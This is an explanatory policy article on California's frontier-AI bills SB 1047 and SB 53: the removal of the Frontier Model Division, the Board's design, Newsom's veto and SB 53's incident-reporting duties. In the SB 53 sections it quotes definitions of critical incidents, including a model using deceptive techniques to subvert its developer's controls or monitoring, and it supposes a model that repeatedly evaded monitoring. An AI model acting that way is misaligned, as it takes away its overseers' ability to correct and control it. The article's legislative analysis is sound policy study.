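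The company also wanted developers to publish redacted protocols instead of filing them with the Division. It suggested a fine-tuning threshold of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater.

### Why the Division disappeared in August

Shortly before the Appropriations Committee acted, Wiener told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, "I'm not interested in passing a symbolic bill," and promised to refuse amendments that would weaken it. The bill came out of the committee without the Division on 15 August, and LegiScan dates the printed text to 19 August.

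The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was one of the groups behind the bill. Its senior policy counsel, Calvin, gave the sponsors' explanation in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, writing that some stakeholders had worried about "excessive institutional overhead". The amendments therefore moved what Calvin considered the Division's "three most important responsibilities" to GovOps, an existing agency, which would update the threshold, issue safety guidance and write regulations for auditors.

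"Overhead" could refer to the state's costs or to the burden on companies of dealing with another office. Critics had raised both complaints since the spring, and California faced a large budget deficit. But Calvin gave no estimate of the savings, and they may have been small, because GovOps would still have needed people who understood frontier models and the Attorney General would have had more documents to handle. The amendments also removed the developer fees that were meant to cover the Division's costs, so taxpayers would have funded the smaller programme without reimbursement.

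TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* credited Anthropic with the amendments in its headline. Anthropic probably influenced the result, since the final bill adopted the published protocols and the transfer to GovOps that it had proposed. Other critics included trade associations, which had objected to the Division since March. Calvin attributed the amendments to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers, but didn't name any of them.

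Anthropic did not get everything it wanted either. GovOps could, at least on paper, lower the threshold as well as raise it, and it would still have issued safety guidance. Calvin also pointed out that GovOps's regulations would be mandatory, unlike the Division's guidance for auditors. The amendments that abolished the Division therefore gave the state more power over audits.

In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the new version as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Its remaining concern about GovOps was the connection between guidance and audits. Developers would not have to follow the guidance or accept an auditor's recommendations, but they would have to hire an auditor, who would use rules written by GovOps to judge whether they had taken "reasonable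 care".

GovOps might, for instance, have recommended a test for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and Tamarack might have considered it and decided that its own test was better. If GovOps also required auditors to report whether developers had used the recommended test, Tamarack's decision would have appeared in a document that it had to publish and send to the Attorney General. The test would still have been optional, but Tamarack would have had more reason to use it.

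A court might have stopped GovOps from going that far, because the bill limited the audit regulations to protecting the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness of the auditing process". Anthropic expected the arrangement to work without unnecessary enforcement, but worried that the wording was ambiguous.

Anthropic opposed prescriptive rules partly because of their timing. In its August letter, it wrote that such rules might make more sense in as little as two or three years, once the industry had established best practices. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, Anthropic argued that regulators "should have the ability to update rules as needed".

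### Where the Division's other tasks went

The Attorney General would have taken over most of the Division's role in receiving filings. Developers would have sent that office their incident reports and annual statements of compliance, and operators of computing clusters would have shown their customer records only to the Attorney General. The amendments also removed the perjury clause, so a false statement would have come under existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency.

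The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists reviewing developers' annual reports first among the Division's duties. The final bill did not give this duty to anyone else. The Attorney General would have received developers' statements but would not have had to read them by a particular date, assess them or publish a summary. No official would have had the job of advising the Attorney General on possible violations, so the Attorney General would have had to hire specialists or rely on auditors and whistleblowers to notice violations.

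Public disclosure replaced some of the Division's work. Under the earlier versions, developers sent their safety protocols to the Division, and the public saw only the Division's summary of their annual certifications. The later version required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, leaving out only what was necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or other confidential information. Outside researchers could then have compared companies' protocols, which the Division's summaries might not have allowed.

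Removing the Division would have meant the public learned less about incidents, because the Division would have had to publish anonymised incident reports and the Attorney General would not. The bill exempted protocols and audit reports held by the Attorney General from California's public records law but did not mention incident reports. A journalist could have requested one, so long as the Attorney General did not find other grounds to refuse.

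The amendments did not reassign several of the Division's tasks, including writing guidance on AI emergencies and appointing its two advisory committees. They also dropped the model jury instructions, but moved much of the instructions' substance into the bill's list of evidence for courts to weigh.

Splitting the work also separated the people who wrote the rules from the information they needed. The Division would have reviewed its guidance in light of developers' certifications. GovOps would not have received those documents, and the bill did not require the Attorney General to share them, though the two offices could have agreed to exchange information. Yet when GovOps updated the threshold, it would have had to consider the computing power used to train models that seemed likely to cause a critical harm. Developers would have included their assessments of those harms in annual statements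 to the Attorney General.

### The Board in the final bill

The enrolled bill, the version that the legislature sent to the governor, enlarged the Board from five members to nine:

| Members | Appointed by |
|---|---|
| One member of the open-source community | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| One member of the AI industry | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| One expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
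| One expert in AI safety | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| One expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| Two academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly |
| Two members with no required background | Senate Rules Committee |

The new membership better matched the bill's subject. It included experts on the kinds of harm that SB 1047 was meant to prevent, and the open-source and industry members no longer made up two-fifths of the Board.

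Members could not take instructions from anyone or do work incompatible with their duties. They also could not hold a financial stake in any organisation the Board regulated, either when appointed or during their terms. Anyone who worked for a frontier developer and held its shares therefore could not have served as the industry member. The governor would have had to look for someone from a smaller AI company, or a former employee of a frontier developer who had sold their stock.

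The bill placed the Board inside GovOps but made it "independent of the Department of Technology". That department is also part of GovOps, so without this phrase the state's technology director might have claimed some authority over the Board. The bill did not explain the phrase. It gave the Board no independence from GovOps, although the Board could refuse to approve GovOps's rules.

The Board's independence from the governor was weaker still. The governor appointed five of the nine members. Members could serve for up to eight consecutive years, but only "at the pleasure of" whoever had appointed them, so the governor could dismiss any of those five at any time. Although members were not allowed to take instructions, they could still lose their seats for making an unwelcome decision. The governor could also appoint and dismiss the executive officer.

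The Board's main power was a veto over the regulations and guidance that GovOps had to produce, neither of which could take effect without its approval. This veto was clearer than the "direct supervision" of the July text, and it covered guidance that developers only had to consider. But the Board could not write its own rules or amend the ones it received. If it rejected a proposed threshold, the threshold would have stayed at 10^26 operations until the Board approved another proposal.

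GovOps had to issue its first threshold regulations, audit regulations and safety guidance by 1 January 2027, and again every year after that. The Board's membership provisions took effect only on 1 January 2026, so the state would have had one year to appoint nine people, confirm five of them in the Senate, consult the public on two sets of regulations and get everything approved. GovOps had to consider similar federal thresholds when setting its own, but did not have to match them. The audit regulations and safety guidance, however, had to be consistent with guidance from NIST and its US AI Safety Institute, both federal bodies. This requirement answered the trade associations' complaint about conflicting standards better than earlier versions of the bill had.

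The August amendments brought compulsory audits forward from 2028 to 2026, but the regulations that auditors had to follow were not due until the start of 2027. Auditors could have spent the first year relying on their profession's best practices, with no binding state rules for judging an AI developer. That period could have lasted longer if the governor or the legislature had been slow to appoint members to the Board, because only the Board could approve the regulations.

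### Was the Board still a regulator?

The drafters seem to have thought of the Board as a regulator, since the conflict-of-interest rule referred to companies subject to the Board's regulation. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, from the AI law database AGORA, also called it "a regulatory board." TechRepublic described a Board that would replace the Division and focus on safety guidance and audits. This overstated the Board's role, because GovOps would have written the guidance and the audit rules.

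A regulator normally writes rules, collects information from companies, checks whether they comply, and acts when they don't. The Board would have had only part of the rule-writing role. It would have received no reports from developers and could not have inspected, investigated or penalized them. Its independence rules were worded much like those for the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created in 2020, but that agency can write regulations, investigate companies and fine them.

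Without the Division, the Board of Frontier Models was closer to a panel that reviewed another agency's rules than to a regulator. Under the bill, GovOps wrote the rules with the Board's approval, private auditors regularly checked developers, and the Attorney General received the reports and enforced the law. Removing the Division took away less enforcement power than the deletion suggests, because the Division had never been able to fine a company or block a release. The bigger loss was a specialised staff to review developers' reports for problems.

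The table compares the version that the Senate passed in May, the July version with both bodies, and the enrolled bill.

| Task | May 2024: Division in CDT | July 2024: Division under the Board, in GovOps | Enrolled bill: GovOps and the Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the compute threshold | Legislature | Division, from 2027 | GovOps, with Board approval, from 2027 |
| Issue safety guidance | Division; developers without an exemption had to implement it | Division; developers had to consider it | GovOps, with Board approval; developers had to consider it |
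| Set standards for auditors | Division, through optional accreditation | Division, through non-binding guidance | GovOps, through binding regulations with Board approval |
| Receive safety protocols | Division | Division | Attorney General; developers also published redacted copies |
| Receive annual compliance documents | Division | Division | Attorney General |
| Review those documents and publish a summary | Division | Division | Nobody |
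| Receive incident reports within 72 hours | Division | Division | Attorney General |
| Publish anonymised incident reports | Division | Division | Nobody |
| Advise the Attorney General on violations | Division | Division | Nobody |
| Obtain customer records from computing clusters | Division or Attorney General | Division or Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Issue guidance on AI emergencies | Division | Division | Nobody |
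| Appoint advisory committees on emergencies and open-source AI | Division | Division | Nobody |
| Draft model jury instructions | Division | Division | Nobody; the bill listed evidence for courts to weigh |
| Charge developers fees | Division | Division | Nobody |
| Sue developers | Attorney General | Attorney General; Labor Commissioner in some whistleblower cases | Attorney General |

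## Did the governor veto the bill because of the new regulator?

The new regulator was probably not the reason for the veto. In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Governor Newsom mentioned the Board of Frontier Models once, when describing the bill, and did not object to the board. His main complaint was that SB 1047 regulated AI models by their size. Many of the bill's supporters didn't believe him and blamed lobbying by the AI industry. Several members of Congress from California had also publicly asked him to veto it. There is some evidence that Newsom was reluctant to create a new state body, but it is mostly indirect.

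### Newsom's objections

According to Newsom (2024), the debate was about whether to regulate models by the cost and computing power of their training or by their "actual risks". He warned that smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as those SB 1047 covered. For example, a company could train a model only on data about viruses for far less than $100 million, and the bill would not have applied to it.

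Wiener had deliberately left less expensive models out of the bill to protect small companies. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quoted on the blog thezvi, saw good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, including keeping the field open to startups. Mowshowitz added that Newsom had warned only weeks earlier about the bill's "chilling effect" on smaller developers. He thought Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill that covered them.

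Newsom also feared that a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", but he offered no evidence that it would. Any law that addresses only part of a danger carries this risk, and the veto left the largest models, as well as smaller ones, without binding state safety rules.

He next objected that SB 1047 took no account of whether a model was used in "high-risk environments", for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to a large model even when the model did something basic. Suppose a shoe shop uses the large model built by Tamarack, the fictional company from the earlier examples, to answer customers' emails, while a hospital uses a small model to decide which patients to treat first. The bill would have covered only Tamarack's model, which is the wrong one to cover if the worry is medical error or discrimination.

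SB 1047, however, was about mass casualties and attacks on infrastructure, and the setting matters less for those harms. The model that answers the shoe shop's emails might also be able to help someone attack a power grid. Tamarack can test for that ability before release, but it can't foresee every customer's plans. If it publishes the model's weights, it can no longer control how people use the model.

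Newsom's last objections concerned evidence and adaptability. He refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but he seems to have meant that the state should study how quickly capabilities and risks were growing before it set rules. He cited the federal AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks and his own agencies' analyses of how AI might threaten California's critical infrastructure as examples of the right approach.

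Newsom was concerned for the industry throughout. He began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried that the bill would curtail innovation that served the public.

### What he conceded

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe, clear and enforceable consequences. A compulsory safety protocol was one of SB 1047's central requirements, so he accepted much of the bill's purpose but rejected its method. He did not say which state body should handle enforcement.

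He also rejected the argument that states should leave national security risks to the federal government. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote, especially if Congress did nothing, as long as it was based on evidence and science. OpenAI, which opposed the bill, and two of the members of Congress who asked him for a veto had argued that the federal government should regulate AI instead of the states.

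### The Board and the other vetoes of that month

Newsom described the Board as "a state entity" that would oversee the development of large models. This overstated its role, since the Board could only approve or reject GovOps's rules. He did not call the Board expensive, unnecessary or badly designed, or mention the bill's cost to the state.

Newsom was usually open about concerns over cost. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024) reprints 66 of his veto messages, and 20 contain the same paragraph about the state's "balanced budget" and the need for discipline over unbudgeted bills. Three of those 20 have the same date as the veto of SB 1047. In one of the three, on a bill about labour agreements for public construction projects (SB 984), he brought up the budget without claiming that the cost would be large or certain, writing only that the new requirements "could result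 in additional cost pressures".

The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) records similar reasons for two other vetoes the governor issued on 22 September. He vetoed AB 1992, on storing carbon in coastal areas and wetlands, because it "creates a new, unfunded program". He also vetoed AB 2022, on emergency plans for mobile home parks, partly because a state department would have needed more staff.

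Newsom also said so when he thought a new post, panel or oversight scheme was a bad idea:

| Bill | What it would have done | Newsom's objection |
|---|---|---|
| SB 892 | Had the Department of Technology (CDT) write a standard for buying automated decision systems | It would disrupt existing work and bring unbudgeted costs |
| SB 983 | Created a task force on alternative fuels | It would strain the Energy Commission's main fund and partly duplicate existing law |
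| SB 1423 | Created an advisory group on rural hospitals | It would cost money and duplicate existing work |
| SB 1463 | Created a director for a disability programme | An existing post already did the job |
| SB 966 | Licensed pharmacy benefit managers, the firms that manage prescription drug coverage | He doubted that an "expansive licensing scheme" would achieve its aims |
| SB 1050 | Set up a way to return property taken for racist reasons | It relied on a state agency that did not exist |
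| SB 1047 | Created the Board of Frontier Models | None aimed at the Board |

SB 966 is the closest comparison. It was another Wiener bill that would have set up state oversight of a powerful industry. Newsom vetoed it a day earlier, and in that veto he directly criticized the regulatory structure.

The governor may have objected to the Board even though he didn't mention it. This was one of the most closely watched vetoes of the year, and a governor might prefer to explain it with arguments about the future of AI rather than the cost of a nine-member panel. The August amendments had also removed the Division, which left less new bureaucracy to criticize. But if the Board had been his main reason, he had standard language for saying so, which he used often that month.

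### Could SB 1047 have kept pace with the technology?

Newsom wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". He did not mention that SB 1047 would have required GovOps to update the compute threshold, the audit rules and the safety guidance every year from 2027, with the Board's approval.

GovOps's power to make annual updates would have answered only some of Newsom's objections. GovOps could not have changed the cost threshold, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech pointed out, so dangerous models that were cheap to train would have stayed exempt. It also could not have rewritten the law to regulate AI in hospitals differently from AI in shoe shops.

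Newsom's objection that the bill was not adaptable enough is much weaker on safety testing and audits, because the bill let officials revise their guidance as they learned which tests were reliable. Newsom could have asked legislators to let GovOps change the cost threshold too, which would have dealt with small but dangerous models but also removed the assurance Wiener had given startups.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, makes it harder to accept his objection to size as the whole explanation for the veto. It also identifies frontier developers by computing power, and adds a revenue test for the largest ones. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53* analysis, amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's definitions by regulation. Newsom therefore accepted a size threshold that state officials had less power to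 update than the one he had vetoed. SB 53 also placed lighter duties on developers and created no new regulator, so it is unclear which of the changes persuaded him to sign.

### How Wiener and the sponsors replied

In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two criticisms are compatible, since a law can cover too few models and still demand too much from the ones it covers. But a governor who held both views would normally want a law that covered more models and demanded less of them, and Newsom did not describe one.

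Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped write it. This was a poor answer, since experts can help draft a law before anyone has good evidence about the risks, and some prominent researchers opposed the bill.

Wiener's complaint about timing was stronger. He said that he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms "during the legislative process when there was time to make changes". He had amended the bill repeatedly for other critics, and he might have changed the size threshold if Newsom had objected to it in June. But Newsom generally took no position on bills before they reached him, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

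Wiener also warned that the veto left companies with only voluntary commitments, which nobody could enforce. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety". In Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), the group's director, Teri Olle, blamed the influence of the "deep pocketed tech industry".

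Neither these statements nor those of the bill's opponents suggested that the Board had caused the veto. CalChamber, which had objected to the Division since March, thanked Newsom for protecting innovation and asked for clear definitions and rules that matched national standards.

### Pressure from the industry

Technology companies and their trade associations lobbied Newsom directly. The day after the legislature's final vote, trade associations told him in SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would undermine innovation, the state's economy and national security. OpenAI had suggested that companies might leave California, according to Fortune (2024). Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the bill applied to any company that served Californians, wherever it was headquartered.

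Another group of opponents wrote in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that the bill's basic fault was that "it regulates model development instead of misuse". Newsom's complaint about deployment was similar, which suggests he had heard the argument and found it convincing.

White and Korte (2024) give the most detailed account of the politics in Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*. They reported that opponents hired well-known lobbying firms, some led by people with ties to Newsom. Ron Conway, an investor who had supported both Newsom and Wiener, opposed the bill. California also depends heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, many of whom work in technology, so a downturn in the industry can quickly cause a budget deficit. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, said a future presidential candidate would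 be afraid to anger technology donors.

Newsom's own remarks are better evidence than a former Wiener aide's opinion of his ambitions. Earlier in September, on stage with his close friend Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, he said of AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that competitiveness." The union leader Lorena Gonzalez complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) that Newsom thought even smart regulation got in the way of moving fast.

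These remarks make it likely that concern for the industry affected the governor's decision, but they don't show that lobbying changed his mind. He may already have agreed with the companies. His spokesperson rejected the idea that he had to be the industry's friend or enemy, and pointed to the other AI bills he had signed that month, including bans on political deepfakes.

The bill's supporters also pressured Newsom. Their joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), reported more than 4,000 calls to his office in September and 7,000 signatures on a petition. More than 125 actors, directors and other entertainers signed a letter asking him to approve the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. Chamber of Progress responded with an AI-generated rock song calling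 for a veto. Newsom told the Times that with bills like this one "it depends on who the last person on the call was". If he was serious, he was open to persuasion until late in the process.

### Opposition from Congress

On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They said it would be unreasonable to expect developers to control everything users did with open-source software (quoted in Roll Call, 2024). The Appropriations Committee removed the Division the same day.

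Two of the eight, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote again on 19 August, this time to the Speaker of the Assembly, with a copy to Newsom. They welcomed the amendments, including the new public reporting, but still opposed the bill. They argued that the standards and tests it relied on were underdeveloped, and that there was "a lack of evidentiary basis for establishing such a restrictive law". They did not object to the Board. Their continued opposition after the Division was removed suggests that the regulator was not their main concern.

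Lofgren and Eshoo's demand for evidence resembles Newsom's. After the veto, Lofgren praised the decision and repeated that any framework should rest on "empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Newsom seems to have accepted their argument about evidence, but he rejected the advice they had given the Speaker that California should defer to Congress.

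Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House and an ally of Newsom, also opposed the bill. White and Korte reported that many people saw this as an attempt to weaken Wiener, who might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections". Less than an hour after the veto, she praised Newsom on social media. The timing is consistent with her having influenced him, but she may just have been pleased with the veto.

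### Reluctance to build a new state body

The best evidence that Newsom vetoed the bill because of the new regulator is that he chose alternatives that didn't require a permanent new office. *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* (Crouse, 2024) reports that he told the Office of Emergency Services to expand its existing work on AI threats and invited a group of outside experts to help develop safeguards.

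Newsom had made similar choices about other bills. When he vetoed SB 892 and SB 1220, which would have restricted AI in public call centres, he wrote that his administration was already working on the problem under a 2023 executive order. When he rejected licences for pharmacy benefit managers, he told an existing agency to propose a way to collect data about them. He appears to have preferred work that his own administration had started and could direct.

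The Board would have reduced the governor's control over AI policy only slightly, since he could have appointed and dismissed a majority of its members. A governor who wanted to keep that control had more reason to worry about the Attorney General, who is elected separately.

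## How did SB 53 divide the work among existing state bodies?

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, created no regulator for frontier AI. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports of serious incidents, the Attorney General takes developers to court, and the Department of Technology (CDT) advises the legislature on which companies to cover. The Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which would have written rules under SB 1047, only hosts a temporary group that plans a public computing cluster. Nobody took over the rest of the work meant for the Frontier Model Division and the Board, such as writing safety guidance and setting standards for auditors.

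### What the governor's experts recommended

The law grew out of a report that Newsom requested when he vetoed SB 1047. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published a draft in March 2025 and the final report on 17 June. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

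*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach on the grounds that developers know the most about their own models. Under this approach, the state should make developers disclose what they know and should make it easier for outsiders to check it.

Developers were disclosing little at the time. The report cited a 2024 index of 14 major developers, in which average transparency scores were 31 percent on reducing risks and 15 percent on the effects of models after release. The group recommended more disclosure about safety practices, security and testing. It often preferred publication to private filings, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens tend to notice harm first and governments have limited resources. It also wanted protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers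 who test models.

The group proposed an incident-reporting system like those for aircraft accidents and vaccine side effects. Developers would have to report certain events, and users could choose to. The list of events should start narrow, so that serious reports were not lost among trivial ones, and officials could expand it as they learned more.

The group thought training compute worked best as a first filter for identifying developers that might need a closer look. It cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models. The state also needed a way to change the threshold and, if necessary, replace the measure it used.

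The report was much vaguer about who should do this work, and it did not propose a particular California agency. It recommended that government run the incident system and share incident reports with agencies that had relevant expertise. It added that existing legal powers might be enough to deal with many of the risks those reports revealed, and that using existing oversight arrangements would reduce "the need for new institutional structures".

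The group also did not claim that existing agencies were ready. Officials would need staff to review and investigate reports, and the group cited an estimate that a federal cybersecurity agency would spend billions of dollars over ten years on a similar task. Some commenters on the draft doubted that California had the technical expertise to regulate AI, a concern the final report listed among the topics outside its scope. Supporters of SB 53 could therefore cite the report to argue for using existing agencies, but not for choosing any particular one.

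### How the bill changed between January and September

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). That spring the bill covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The Senate Judiciary Committee argued in April that whistleblowers mattered because most government bodies could not properly evaluate frontier models without inside information. The bill did nothing to build up the government's own expertise. It passed the Senate 37 to 0 in May.

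In July, three weeks after the Working Group's final report, Wiener added the main duties for developers. They would have to publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. Wiener's press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented these duties as based on the group's recommendations and called the bill "a work in progress".

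The July bill gave the Attorney General other duties, which the Assembly Appropriations Committee described in August. The Attorney General could have changed the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. From 2030, each large developer would have hired an auditor every year to check whether it was following its own protocol, and the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a summary. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee chose 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

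This was the closest SB 53 came to having a single regulator. One office would have collected the reports, decided which companies the law covered, received the audit summaries and sued violators. Developers would still have faced less risk from lawsuits than under SB 1047. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that the new bill did not make them liable for harm their models caused, a change Wiener announced as "No liability" on social media.

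Under the 2 September version of the bill, the Attorney General would still have received incident reports and had the power to write regulations, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Amendments on 5 September directed the reports to Cal OES instead and replaced the regulations with advice from CDT. The committee held a new hearing on 11 September and warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Assembly passed the bill the next day by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate agreed to the changes on 13 September by 29 to 8.

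| | April 2025 | July 2025 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Nobody | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Who can change which developers are covered | Legislature | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from CDT |
| Compulsory audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Developers' assessments of risk from using models internally | No duty | Published | Confidential summaries to Cal OES |
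| Maximum civil penalty | None | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

### Why the Attorney General lost the reports

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said all the changes since July were made "to address opposition concerns". It did not explain why incident reports should go to Cal OES rather than the Attorney General's office.

Wiener's office did not explain it either. His communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked to TechNet, a trade association. When the newsroom asked who had made particular edits and why, a spokesperson said the office was "unable to answer these questions".

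One possible reason for separating incident reporting from enforcement is that companies may be more open with an office that cannot sue them. The Working Group described a similar arrangement in aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports for the regulator. But the separation in SB 53 is weak, because Cal OES may pass incident reports to other state agencies, including the Attorney General's office.

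The change also suited Newsom. Cal OES, unlike the Attorney General, answers to the governor, and Newsom had already asked it to expand its work on AI threats when he vetoed SB 1047. His office took part in the discussions, but there is no public evidence that it asked for the change. The Department of Justice had also warned that it could not do the work without more money, though Cal OES would need more staff too.

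### Which developers the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The San Francisco Public Press counted five companies that met both tests when Newsom signed the bill: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

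Every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents and publish a short report with each new model, with basics such as its intended uses. Large developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their model weights and use outside evaluators. They must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any important change within 30 days. The law sets no minimum standard for what developers promise in the framework, so more cautious companies take on stricter obligations.

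CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected to the revenue test. They accurately quoted the Working Group's warning about company size and argued that the bill ignored small firms with dangerous models. But the Working Group had also accepted that exempting small businesses could make sense if the aim was to protect startups. SB 53 exempts smaller frontier developers from the framework but not from reporting incidents.

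### What counts as a critical safety incident

The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their unauthorised modification or exfiltration (removal from the developer's systems), if this kills or physically injures someone;
- harm that occurs when a "catastrophic risk", as the law defines it, becomes reality;
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"; and
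- a frontier model using "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

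- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

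A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That authority does not have to be Cal OES, because the Assembly committee thought law enforcement could respond faster. The developer must still report the incident to Cal OES within the 15 days.

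CalChamber and the other associations complained that a developer might not know all the facts after 15 days. This is a minor problem, because the first report can be short and the developer may amend it later.

Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a model built by Tamarack, the fictional company from the earlier examples. Under the final version of SB 1047, Tamarack would have had 72 hours to report the theft if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, Tamarack has to report the theft only if someone is hurt as a result. If criminals use the stolen model two months later in an attack that injures people, Tamarack has 15 days to report it after discovering that this has happened.

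The July version would have required a report as soon as a theft created a safety risk. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told the San Francisco Public Press that a theft of weights should be "a huge, huge red flag" for the authorities. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, said that thieves with full control of a model could retrain it to remove its safeguards.

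Of the four kinds of incident in SB 53, only the one on deceptive models clearly requires a report before anyone suffers harm. This is probably the most serious weakness in the definition. The Working Group recommended starting with a narrow list, but a narrow list can still include events that have not yet hurt anyone. The group noted that reporting systems in other fields collect near misses as well as accidents.

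### What Cal OES does

Cal OES must give developers and the public a way to report critical safety incidents. A report must include the date, a short description, why the event qualifies, and whether it was connected with the developer's internal use of a model. Cal OES must review the reports that developers send but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Cal OES also receives confidential summaries from large developers about catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The Assembly committee wanted these summaries because serious risks can appear well before a release, and developers publish their other assessments only when they release a model. The summaries are due every three months, unless a developer tells the agency in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule.

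CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thought quarterly summaries were unnecessary. They wrote that Cal OES would need "ironclad safeguards" to keep criminals and foreign adversaries from stealing the summaries, or the requirement "could unintentionally make us less safe". They also claimed that the Working Group had warned against this level of disclosure.

The passage the associations quoted does not support that claim. It advised care with specific vulnerabilities and advance notice to the companies that could fix them. Elsewhere, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that companies could give sensitive commercial information to the government "at little risk" if the government had good information security. The associations made a stronger argument when they questioned whether Cal OES had such security. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests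 and limits access to staff with a specific need to know, but leaves technical protection to Cal OES.

The law also does not require anyone to read the summaries. The duty to review covers only incident reports. So does the annual report that Cal OES must send to the legislature and the governor from 1 January 2027, which presents the information in anonymised and combined form. If a developer disclosed in a quarterly summary that a model had repeatedly evaded its monitoring, Cal OES could file the summary without responding. Cal OES would probably read it, but SB 53 gives the office no power to demand more information, inspect the company or order it to stop using the model.

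Cal OES may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. It must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

Cal OES may write regulations for only one purpose, which is to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident reporting rules. The federal standard must be at least roughly as strict as the state's and must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to California, so Cal OES could receive less information if it uses this power.

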